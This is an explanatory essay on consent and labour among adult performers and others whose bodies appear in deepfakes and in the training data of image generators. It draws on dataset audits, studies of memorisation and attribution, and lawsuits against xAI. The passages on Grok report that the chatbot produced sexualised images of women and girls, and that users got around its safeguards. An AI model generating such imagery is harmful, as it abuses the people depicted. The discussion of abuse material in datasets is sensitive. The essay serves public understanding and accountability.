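# The people whose bodies train and appear in image-generating AI: consent, labour and who counts

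## Who are the people behind the bodies in generated images?

A face-swap deepfake is an image or video in which software has replaced one person's face with another's and left the original body in place. It therefore shows at least two people. The person whose face was added is nearly always a woman and often famous. The person whose body appears is usually an adult performer, someone who appears in sexual images or video as paid work, for a studio or independently. Newer programs can work without the original footage. A generative image model is a program that learns from many captioned images or videos, called its training data, and produces new ones on request. If the request is for a naked body, the result depends on the pictures of real bodies in that data.

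Public argument about sexual deepfakes has mostly been about the face. Samantha Cole, a journalist who was writing about deepfakes before they had a name, objected to this in 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind*. Cole wrote that there are "at least two people in every deepfake", and that the one whose face an algorithm has covered is "almost always a porn worker". The wider term in Cole's title, "sex workers", includes adult performers and anyone else who sells sexual services or performances.

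Nobody has measured that "almost always", but it is a fair guess for face swaps. A sexual face swap starts from a sexual video, and commercial pornography is the largest supply, though not the only one. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what was then the most prominent site for such videos, which has since closed. Its rules banned scenes of rape and abuse but let uploaders off with a warning if the source video was "professional porn". That exception would have had no purpose if all the source videos were professional. Cole's "at least" also matters, because a scene with two performers and one swapped face involves three people.

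### From pasted heads to generated bodies

People made these composites long before AI. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, trace them from darkroom work through mass-market photo editors. In MIT Technology Review (2026), Jessica Klein reports a performer's account of fake nudes of a television star that circulated in the 1970s, made by pasting cut-out faces onto other bodies. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told Klein that about twenty years ago a client searched for a film star's name and found one of her own videos with the star's face on it. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* (2026) describes the women in the old montages as "decapitated" and says people rarely talked about them.

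The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit username. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reports that the user opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017, for pornographic videos to which deep-learning software had added female celebrities' faces. Cole and colleagues at Motherboard published the first in-depth article that December. By mid-January, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, forum members had built an application that let people make the videos without programming. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018. Many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes, which shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.

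Unlike these earlier methods, an app that appeared in June 2019 did not need a performer's video. It took a photograph of a clothed woman and generated the parts of her body that the clothes had covered. Ajder and colleagues note that it failed on men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Services like this are now called nudification apps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes them as a fast-growing business worth many millions of dollars. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of South Korea, documents a chat room with over 220,000 participants where a bot returned a sexual deepfake within seconds of receiving a woman's photograph.

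General-purpose models came next. In December 2025 users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Silverstein told Klein that real performers' bodies have become less and less common in deepfakes over the last few years, at least in a form anyone could identify. In Silverstein's experience, much of the new material combines a real face with an AI-generated body.

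This changes what Cole's sentence means. The second person in a face swap is a particular person, with a name and a date of filming, but the body in a nudified photograph derives from a great many people, so there is no single second person to find.

### What training on captioned images means

Developers collect a very large number of pictures, mostly from the web, with accompanying text such as captions, titles and descriptions. In the usual method, the software covers a picture with random speckle, and the model estimates which speckle to remove, using the text as a clue. The software then compares the estimate with the original and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next estimate slightly better. After many millions of rounds, those numbers encode regularities, such as how skin catches light, how an arm joins a shoulder, and which shapes go with which words. To answer a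 request, the model starts from pure speckle and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the words is left. The finished model is a file of numbers and does not look up stored photos, so AlgorithmWatch's description of nudification apps as "remixing existing photos of nude bodies" is loose. But the apps do depend on such photos, because a model trained without any nude bodies would have little basis for generating one.

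### Three ways to use a body

A person's body can end up in a generated image through copying, imitation or absorption, and their chance of finding out differs in each case.

A face swap copies the performer's own pixels from the neck down, so she may recognise them. Klein describes Jennifer (a pseudonym), who in 2023 ran her new professional headshot through a facial recognition program and got back one of her old videos with a stranger's face on it. She recognised the garish background from a video she had shot around 2013. The program had apparently matched the cheekbones, brow and chin shape that remained from her own face. Other performers hear from fans who recognise their tattoos and scars. Some hire firms such as Takedown Piracy, which computes a digital fingerprint from tens of thousands of visual points in a video and can match a copy even after someone has changed the face. But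 if someone erases a birthmark or resizes a body part, a performer can be sure that the body is hers and still be unable to show it. When Silverstein asks such clients how they know, they say that it just looks like them.

A generated image can imitate a real person without copying an original scene. A personalised model is a general image model trained further on pictures of one person, so that it reproduces that person in any pose or setting. Ding and colleagues put the number of these models built to make sexual images of people without their consent in the tens of thousands. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that the people imitated include minor YouTubers and Instagram users with little public record. The person imitated can often recognise the likeness, because whoever ordered it needs it to be recognisable, though she may never learn of one that stays on one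 man's computer. The performer Tanya Tate learned of hers when a fan, close to tears, asked whether she knew him. He had sent $20,000 to a scammer using an AI version of her. Klein does not say how the scammer made it.

In absorption, a person's pictures are among the millions from which a general model learned. No frame of the output matches a frame of her video, and her tattoo does not appear on anyone. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Klein that these systems are "a black box", and that it is a "reasonable assumption" that online pornography went into them. That remains an inference for any particular app, though auditors have found pornography in several large public training datasets.

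Identifiability means whether someone can tell who is in an image, using the image and other available information. It has little to do with how many people a use affects. Copying takes from one or a few performers, who are sometimes still recognisable, whereas absorption may take from everyone who ever put a picture online, none of whom can identify their own contribution to the result.

### Who they are

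"Depicted person" is a useful general term for anyone whose face or body was on camera for an image that somebody later uses, whether or not others can recognise them. Adult performers are central to the issue, but their situations differ. Studio performers worked under a release, a contract that permits the recording and use of their performance. Independent creators run small businesses; one, Allie Eve Knox, told Klein about the costs of equipment and locations and the hours she spends on editing and marketing. Retired performers may have left the work years before the technology existed. Jennifer, who calls herself "a very minor performer", made her videos in her early twenties and is now a psychotherapist.

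Other people did not choose to be in sexual footage, and some of them were filmed under coercion. How many were coerced is part of a long dispute about pornography. Benn notes in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that prominent critics, including Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, have based their case on harm to people in the adult industry, while those who regard performing as work like any other see coercion as a crime against some performers that does not describe the experience of the rest. The dispute bears on who is in the training data, because a video file copied from a website carries no reliable sign of whether the people in it were coerced.

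The people in these images also include abused children and people whose private pictures an ex-partner or a thief made public. Such private pictures are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers real or fabricated sexual images made or shared without the consent of a person shown. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites academic investigators who, in late 2023, found hundreds of pictures of children being sexually abused in a public dataset that developers had used to train well-known image models. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) differs from everything else here because no release, payment or later permission could make its use acceptable.

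The last group, people who have photographs online but no connection to sexual imagery, usually supplies the face. Han and colleagues found 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most with hardly any following, in over 300 videos. The South Korean study describes a teacher whose student used her family's wedding photographs as the source. But a general model also learns about bodies from photographs of clothed people, so this group can contribute to the generated body as well as the face.

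Performers can also have their faces used in generated images. Han and colleagues came across a buyer who wanted one performer's face put into another's scene because the first had never done that kind of scene. AlgorithmWatch interviewed a British sex worker who found a picture of herself kissing a celebrity she had never kissed. Dividing people into women whose faces are used and performers whose bodies are used would leave out both cases.

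### What the counts counted

Researchers have produced figures for deepfake videos, their views, their uploaders and the women whose faces appear in them, but the main prevalence studies give no figure for the people whose bodies appear.

The best-known figure is from 2019, when Ajder and colleagues at the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. Of these 14,056 pornographic videos, 13,254 were on sites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites. They reported that 100% of the subjects on the five largest dedicated sites they analysed were women and 99% worked in entertainment. The *International AI Safety Report* still cited the 96% figure and the finding about women in January 2025.

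Their appendix explains who counted as a "subject". The researchers extracted names from the videos' titles and page data, then looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of well-known people and things, to get gender, nationality and profession. Titles name the celebrity whose face is used to sell the video but not the performer whose body it shows, so the performers are missing from the data. The method would also tend to miss private individuals, who have no Wikidata entry, so the 99% figure probably overstates the share of victims who were famous. Henry Ajder, who led the research, told IEEE Spectrum in *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that they "didn’t find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man". That can only be true of the added faces, since men's bodies are common in heterosexual pornography.

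Later writers have treated the figure as evidence about porn performers. Benn cites Deeptrace for the claim that 99% of pornographic deepfakes mapped women's faces onto those of porn actors. Deeptrace's 99% is the share of targets who worked in entertainment, and Ajder and colleagues never recorded who the actors in the source videos were. Benn's description of the practice is very likely right, but it isn't based on a count.

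Han and colleagues had far richer data. In late 2023 they collected data on 42,986 videos with over 1.5 billion views between them, and found 3,803 named individuals in the tags. They looked up the 1,942 who appeared most often. Of these, 95.3% were women, and 14% fell well short of the site's own threshold for celebrity. They define the target as the person "whose likeness is abused out of context", but unlike Deeptrace, they add that sex workers whose bodies appear without consent are also harmed and need future study. Their table of occupations includes 65 sex workers, about 3% of those they looked up, but these are people whose faces were put on other bodies. The table leaves out the performers whose bodies were used, although the site's users traded information on which sex workers' bodies matched which targets.

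Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro extended the measurements to September 2025. They asked whether Congress's passage of a US law against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and the closure of MrDeepFakes the following week, had reduced activity on three other forums. They found that activity had held steady or grown. They counted posts, contributors and requests, not faces or bodies.

This is partly because neither they nor Han and colleagues downloaded the videos, a sensible precaution with sexual material that the people in it may never have agreed to share. That left the researchers with only text to study, which is about the face.

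Counting copied bodies would be possible. Takedown Piracy has fingerprinted more than half a billion videos and has had 130 million removed from Google. Its chief operating officer, Reba Rocket, told Klein that she has not tracked how many of those had someone else's face on a performer's body.

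## What is known about whose bodies are in the training data?

A performer can sometimes find a copy of her scene, but it is harder for her to learn whether a model was trained on her pictures, because outsiders can search training data only when somebody has published it. Auditors have searched several published datasets and found pornography, voyeuristic photographs and images of child abuse. Most commercial developers keep their data secret, so outsiders rely on claims in lawsuits, which courts have yet to test, and on inferences from how developers usually gather pictures.

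### Audits of public image datasets

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, audited 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that researchers had used for about a decade to train programs to recognise objects. They used software to count faces, estimate ages and genders, and score each category for sexual content. Based on the scores, they searched five clothing categories by hand and confirmed 62 images that were pornographic, exposed someone's genitals, or were taken by voyeurs photographing women on beaches or up their skirts.

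The count of 62 pictures in 1.2 million is a minimum, because Prabhu and Birhane's hand search was narrow and they counted a picture as pornographic only if it also carried pornographic text. Depending on the software used to count them, the data contained between 101,070 and 132,201 people. Prabhu and Birhane also listed ImageNet and five other large collections, and put the number of consensual images in each at zero. They based that figure on the curators' practice of taking photographs from the web without asking anyone, not on a survey of the people pictured.

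Some of these people were easy to identify. Prabhu and Birhane used a commercial face search to match people in the non-consensual pictures, mostly women, to their real names, and found teachers, medical professionals and professors among them. They withheld the details to avoid drawing attention to the pictures. They also warned that sex workers identified this way may be in danger where their work is illegal or despised.

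ImageNet's makers wanted pictures of objects, and the sexual images got in by accident, even though paid workers were checking labels. Its successors relied on automation. LAION, a German non-profit, built its datasets by extracting image links, and the descriptions that websites attach to the images, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, which had about 400 million of these pairs. They typed words into a search tool for the dataset and found pornography and images of rape. This method can show that such images are present, but not what share of the dataset they make up.

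LAION's next dataset, LAION-5B, has 5.86 billion image-text pairs. LAION's own software tagged about 3% of them as unsafe, meaning probably sexual. That is well over 100 million images, but the number of people in them is unknown. The automatic tag also catches drawings and harmless pictures, and one performer may appear in thousands of images.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Its researchers took links that LAION's own software had rated as unsafe and compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so that nobody had to look at them. They reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The real number was probably higher, because the method misses abuse images that no one has catalogued and images that had already gone offline. LAION withdrew the dataset within days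 and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Neither step could affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on the dataset.

Stability AI researchers trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, on a selection from LAION's data, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) says LAION-5B also made early versions of Midjourney and Google's Imagen possible.

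Recent research has turned to a larger dataset, CommonPool, which appeared in April 2023. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), it has 12.8 billion image-text pairs from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022, so most of the pictures were online before the public had heard of image generators. Like LAION's curators, CommonPool's published a table of links instead of the images, so each user has to download the pictures from the original websites. If a performer deletes a photograph, later users will not get it from her site, but earlier users keep their copies. CommonPool had passed two million downloads by July 2025. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* notes that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

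These newer studies cover different subjects from the earlier audits. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* is about personal information, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* is about how website owners refuse consent, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* is about the software that picked out attractive images. None was designed to measure how much pornography a current dataset contains. The LAION-5B figures are therefore still the most useful, although they describe a dataset from 2022.

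### Nude images that researchers collected on purpose

To block nudity, websites need software that recognises it. Researchers usually train that software on real nude pictures, so the training data includes sexual images by design. In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues (2025) reviewed how computer scientists obtain and handle these images. They searched for papers by keyword, kept those from computer science venues that used real nude images, and read the resulting 153 by hand against a fixed set of questions.

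None of the 153 papers discussed whether the people in the pictures had consented. More than half printed nude images as examples, sometimes with the faces uncovered. Almost two-thirds built a new dataset. A fifth of those gave no source for the pictures, and others took them from search engines, social networks and forums where people often post intimate images without permission. Some researchers deliberately collected from communities devoted to abusive content. One team used pictures it described as coming from "hidden or self cameras", and a few used search terms broad enough to bring in minors.

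About a quarter of the papers described people labelling the images by hand, in some cases marking body parts or sexual acts, but did not make clear who the labellers were or what stopped them from keeping copies. Five papers released their new datasets publicly. Most did not mention protection against leaks or plans to delete the pictures.

Cintaqia and colleagues call researchers' distribution of such images a form of image-based sexual abuse. That description fits a hidden-camera picture better than a studio publicity still, and the shares above do not separate the two. Cintaqia and colleagues argue that the distinction does not excuse the researchers, because consent to publish a nude picture does not cover its use in research the person had never heard of. They accept that nudity detection is worth having, and propose a data trust of images from people who have consented.

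In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, a report on NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult pornography websites. The charity compared the images with its records of known abuse material and reviewed the results by hand. It found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be sexual abuse or exploitation material, or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The charity did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so this count is also a minimum.

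The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The site distributing it removed the images in question after the charity sent a removal notice. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a detector trained on it. The charity examined 50 of these works more closely and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the detector. Researchers in the second group may never have held an illegal image, but the detector they used had been trained on some.

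Part of NudeNet came from adult websites, so it is also fairly direct evidence that adult performers' pictures have been used to train AI, though this program recognises naked bodies rather than generating them.

### What survivors allege about Grok

On 26 August 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe 1 filed a proposed class action against xAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026), her abuse began before she was old enough for school, and her abuser recorded it to distribute the images. The images have circulated online since at least the early 2000s. She alleges that xAI trained Grok's image and video features on them and that Grok has since generated new sexual images of her. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), this appears to be the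 first publicly reported case to allege that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

Part of her argument starts from X's terms of service, which her lawyers say treat public posts as training data by default. People have posted abuse images on X, so xAI probably trained on some of them. The terms also cover what Grok produces, so the lawyers argue that an illegal image Grok generated could help to train the next version. If that is right, the quantities could be large. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that users had made and posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

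This argument is incomplete because a company may filter out some of the data that its terms of service allow it to use. Known abuse images are the easiest kind to filter out because their digital fingerprints are on file. The plaintiff would need xAI's records to prove that the company did not remove them.

She also relies on what Grok produced. According to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), her complaint says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated images of her. CyberScoop also reports a claim that known fingerprints of her abuse material have turned up in Grok deepfakes on X. Even if true, this would not settle where the images came from. Grok can alter pictures that users give it, so someone could have uploaded an old abuse image and asked for a new version. A fingerprint match fits that explanation at least as well as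 it fits training, because a match normally indicates a copy or a light edit of a known file. xAI might be liable under either explanation.

She is seeking at least $150,000 per violation under a federal law for victims of child sexual abuse images, and an order requiring xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports that the class could include thousands of people.

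xAI did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment, and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to AFP. Elon Musk had written in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. In November, when Oregon and Virginia sued over the images that Grok had generated, the company answered with a statement, which Silverman quotes at length. It blamed users who had worked to get around the safeguards, and said that the company screens every prompt and checks every output. Nothing in the quoted passages concerns training data. By early December 2026 the press had reported no ruling on Jane Doe's claim.

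In a January 2026 class action, plaintiffs alleged that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, does not use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data. They infer this from what Grok can produce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. In a separate case, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI. In July 2026 their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser and Baehr-Jones Law, added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that it trained its models on CSAM and that these models became the basis for nudification apps.

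More public evidence supports the allegation against Stability AI, because LAION-5B was open and the Stanford team could search it. But the team's count of abuse images was for LAION-5B as a whole, and a developer that trained on only part of the dataset may have used many of those images or hardly any.

### Why outsiders cannot check a closed model

The company behind a closed model keeps the training data private, and usually the model file too. Outsiders can type a request and look at the result. Even if they had the file, it would not list the pictures the model was trained on.

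Prompting the model gives ambiguous results. If it does not produce a naked person when asked, it may never have learned how, or separate software may have blocked the request. If it does, it has presumably learned from nude bodies of some kind, but the picture does not reveal whose. A reproduction of one particular photograph would be much stronger evidence, but the tester would need to have the photograph already to recognise it. An outsider could not lawfully try this with child abuse images. In November the company itself described attempting to create such material as "a serious crime".

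Researchers have had trouble getting even information that is less sensitive than training data. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) studies the sexual images that Grok was producing on X. In late 2025 the researchers applied for access to public posts under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a route to data for studying systemic risks, but X turned them down. They collected posts anyway, by a method that they say probably broke the platform's rules. The training data is much harder to get than these posts, which anyone could see on X.

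Disclosure laws have done little to change this so far. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of public generative AI systems to publish "high-level" information about their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a way to enforce compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published disclosures of varying detail by the deadline, according to a legal update on Mondaq. xAI sued to block the law, but in March 2026 a federal judge declined to stop its enforcement because xAI had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*. The EU's disclosure rules also require only a summary. A performer could perhaps learn from a high-level description that a company had used web images, but not whether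 hers were among them.

Lawsuits may reveal more, since a court can order a company to hand over records. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause a class action by women over Grok deepfakes of them, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The case is about Grok's outputs, but how xAI built the model could still become relevant.

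Developers have good reason not to disclose their training data. After LAION published its data, auditors found abuse images in it and copyright owners sued. A company that had trained on the same web pages in secret would have been less exposed to both problems. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports that developers have become cautious about disclosing training data, which makes it hard to tell how far current models still rely on LAION. Prabhu and Birhane raised this concern in 2020, noting that influential papers already relied on a private collection of more than 300 million images that outsiders could not inspect. They argued that open access was a precondition for any audit. The shortage of findings about closed models is not evidence that their data is cleaner.

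### How strong is the "reasonable assumption"?

Farid assumes that these systems learned from online pornography. How reasonable that is depends on the system and on what exactly one is assuming.

Much of the web is pornography, so a developer who gathers billions of images from it will collect some pornography unless it is filtered out. Auditors found sexual images in ImageNet, whose makers were looking for objects, and in both LAION datasets, whose makers took nearly everything. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the images it used to train DALL-E, its early image model, but did say they came from the internet.

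A second reason applies to nudification apps, which depend on nude pictures. Their makers may have collected these themselves or, as Lieff Cabraser alleges, started from an open model that had already learned from some. Some could have trained on images from another generator, but then the same question applies to the pictures that generator learned from.

It is less certain that the bodies belonged to adult performers. Nude images online also include art, medical photographs, amateur pictures and material posted without permission. Commercial pornography is plentiful and comes with the descriptive titles and tags that developers need for training, so it would be surprising if performers were missing. But no audit has sorted the people in a training set by occupation or by whether they agreed to be filmed, so the proportion who were performers is unknown.

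The assumption is weakest for a particular company or person. If Google and OpenAI do filter out sexual content, as the January plaintiffs believe, their models may have been trained on much less pornography than an unfiltered model. A studio may have better evidence, such as download records; the adult film company Strike 3 alleges in a copyright case that Meta downloaded its films for AI training, which Meta denies. An independent performer usually has no comparable evidence, so although she may reasonably think it likely that some model has been trained on her work, she cannot show which one.

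Filtering can also rely on performers' bodies, even when it keeps every performer out of the image model. To remove nude images from billions of others, a developer needs software that recognises nudity, and Cintaqia and colleagues found that researchers typically train such software on nude images scraped from the internet.

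## What does a model take from one person's pictures?

A performer who could prove that a developer had trained a model on her pictures still would not know how much of them the model had retained. It might be nearly a whole photograph, or too little for any test to detect. Following one picture through training helps explain why the range is so wide.

### What happens to one picture

In training, as already described, software mixes random speckle, or noise, into a picture, and the model estimates that noise with the caption as a clue. To a computer, the picture is a long list of numbers, x, and the noise is an equally long list of random numbers, ε. With t for the noise level and c for the caption, the size of the model's error, called the loss, is

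L = ‖ε − f(√aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, t, c; θ)‖²

Here f is the model and θ is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The quantity aₜ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level rises, so the mixture ranges from the clean picture to pure noise. The double bars and the square mean that the software subtracts the estimate from the true noise, number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula without a caption, and *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) includes one.

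The software then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It bases each adjustment on the average loss across a batch of pictures.

One picture contributes little to this process. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, used a close relative of this method to train a model with 1.2 billion weights on 7.94 million pictures. They made 100,000 adjustments to the weights, each averaged over a batch of 256 pictures. Each picture was therefore used about three times on average, and supplied 1/256 of the adjustment each time. Later batches changed the same weights again, so no weight can be assigned to a single picture.

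Stable Diffusion also doesn't have room to store all its training pictures. The version that Nasr and colleagues tested had 890 million weights and 160 million training pictures, or between five and six weights per picture. A single picture at that model's resolution takes nearly 800,000 numbers. The model could still hold close copies of a few pictures.

### Near-copies

To look for such copies, Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures that recurred most often in the training data and used each one's caption to generate 500 images. They used a distance measure to confirm 94 near-copies among the resulting 175 million images, and found 13 more by checking the thousand most likely candidates by eye. They give the total as 109, though these figures add up to 107. In 58% of the copied pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person.

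That is roughly one in 3,200 of the pictures most likely to be copied, so the rate for ordinary pictures in that model was probably far lower. Google's Imagen, a larger model with a smaller training set, copied at a higher rate, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most repeated pictures and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that each occurred only once. Repetition raises the risk, but a picture that appears once can still be copied. A publicity still that hundreds of websites have copied seems more likely to be reproduced than a photograph a performer posted once and deleted.

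Those models are old, but researchers still treat copying as an unsolved problem. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how it arises. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models are more likely to memorise typical pictures, which seems to conflict with the finding that Imagen memorised unusual ones. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on findings that particular words in a request trigger copying. It proposes a fix during generation, since people who build on someone else's model cannot redo its training. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (October 2026) also examines remedies.

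### A likeness learned from captions

A model can also reproduce a person's likeness without reproducing any picture of them. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was plainly Obama, but no training picture closely matched it. The training data had paired his name with many different pictures of him, and the model had learned to link the name with the face.

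In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures of a person a model needs to imitate their likeness. They counted the training pictures of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, generated 1,000 images of each person, and scored the likeness with face recognition software. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the scores jumped at about 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. In version 2.1, the figures were 369 and 527. These are estimates because the researchers compared different people within a finished model rather than retraining it with more or fewer pictures of the same person. Volunteers' judgements of the likenesses matched the threshold in 82.5% of cases.

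Some of the exceptions are relevant to performers. One actor seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model drew her well because another 12,177 carried a different spelling of her name. Another woman had 706 pictures but was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her badly. A model might therefore draw a performer badly even after training on a great deal of her work, if she has used several unrelated stage names and nearly always appears beside a partner. It would probably do better with a star who has thousands of captioned solo stills. Verma and colleagues judged likenesses by the face alone, so their results don't show whether a name can also reproduce a particular body.

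### Personalised models

Almost everything the extra training adds to a personalised model comes from one person's photographs, so the link to her is much clearer than in general training. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that researchers can recover some of the original photographs from shared models. But if she is clothed in those photographs, the general model has to supply the rest of the body from what it learned from other people.

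Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted publicly shared personalised models. On one site they found 34,439 that uploaders had labelled as depicting a celebrity, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. They also checked 2,083 models of real people by hand, across two sites, and judged that 96% depicted women. Uploaders used the "celebrity" label loosely, including for one woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers found no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

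Adult performers are prominent among the targets. Of the 100 most downloaded models with the "celebrity" label, 14 depicted adult performers, compared with 46 for people from film and television and 25 for musicians. Like the counts of deepfake videos, this count covers people whose own likeness someone wanted and omits the people whose pictures were used to train the underlying model to draw bodies.

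It is unclear how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Only 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but the site banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images for ethical reasons, and it is impossible to tell from a download what someone made with the model. Their total also leaves out models that their makers kept private.

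### A contribution to bodies in general

Performers' pictures, along with millions of others, help set the weights the model uses whenever it draws a body. Pictures of most performers probably leave neither a near-copy nor a likeness in the model.

A model's errors can suggest what its training pictures lacked. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion models cropped 54% of male nudes at the waist, but covered or left out the genitals in only 18% of female nudes. When the models drew male genitals, they often merged them with female ones. The researchers did not inspect the training data, but they infer that it contained many more nude women than nude men, which would plausibly explain why the models drew male bodies poorly.

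Video models presumably learn in a similar way, picking up how bodies move from footage. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a few openly released video models becoming the main tools for making sexual deepfake videos, as happened earlier with still images. They studied who uses which model, not how the models learn movement. The experiments below all concern still images.

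### Removing one person, and removing everyone

Attribution research tries to measure how much particular training pictures influence a generated image. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) frames the basic method, leave-one-out, as asking how different a model's output would look if it had never trained on a given picture. Researchers retrain the model without that picture, start both versions from the same random noise, and compare the results.

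Training one large model can cost millions of dollars, so nobody can retrain it without each picture in turn to see what changes. The usual substitute is an influence estimate, which uses the trained model's calculations to predict what would change if a picture had counted for slightly less. Another approach makes the trained model "unlearn" some of its data and measures the difference.

These shortcuts vary in quality. In a test with ten classes of small pictures, Murata and colleagues measured how often each method identified the same most influential class as full retraining. Their unlearning method matched retraining 72.7% of the time. Methods that estimate the influence of single pictures and add up the estimates by class matched it between 11.8% and 71.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 16 art styles in Stable Diffusion, the unlearning method matched retraining only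 45.6% of the time.

Even if one person's pictures could be removed from a model exactly, its output might barely change. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) built models out of parts that had each trained on about half the data. By switching off the parts that had used a given source, they could remove its influence exactly, without retraining. In their largest test on faces, they could do this for any one of 8,192 celebrities. Removing a single source changed the output less as the amount of training data grew. They extrapolate that with 100 million pictures the change would be almost invisible, though their largest set had only 162,770. Sometimes removing a training picture very like the output made no perceptible difference. A performer who recognises her own build in a generated body may therefore be right about the resemblance, but the resemblance does not show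 that the output depended on her pictures.

Removing larger groups of pictures does have an effect. In smaller tests, Dai and Gifford removed a whole class, such as one handwritten digit, and their models generated that class much less often. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that removing the 1,000 most influential pictures for a given image and retraining the model visibly distorted the result.

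An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 10,000 performers each have one picture in a dataset. A model's skill at drawing nude bodies, on a scale from 0 to 1, is n ÷ (n + 100), where n is the number of performers still in the data.

| Performers in the data | Skill | Loss compared with all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.990099 | none |
| 9,999 | 0.990098 | 0.000001 |
| 5,000 | 0.980392 | 0.009707 |
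| 100 | 0.500000 | 0.490099 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.990099 |

Removing any one performer's picture from a set of 10,000 lowers the model's performance by about a millionth, because the other 9,999 make up for almost all of the loss. These individual losses add up to about 0.01, but removing every picture lowers performance by 0.99. Individual scores therefore miss about 99% of what the group contributes.

Some researchers instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each performer adds when performers join the dataset one at a time, over every possible order. Since the performers are interchangeable here, each gets an equal share of the total. That share is 0.000099, about a hundred times her leave-one-out score. The choice of rule would therefore affect any payment based on these scores, and the model doesn't determine which rule to use.

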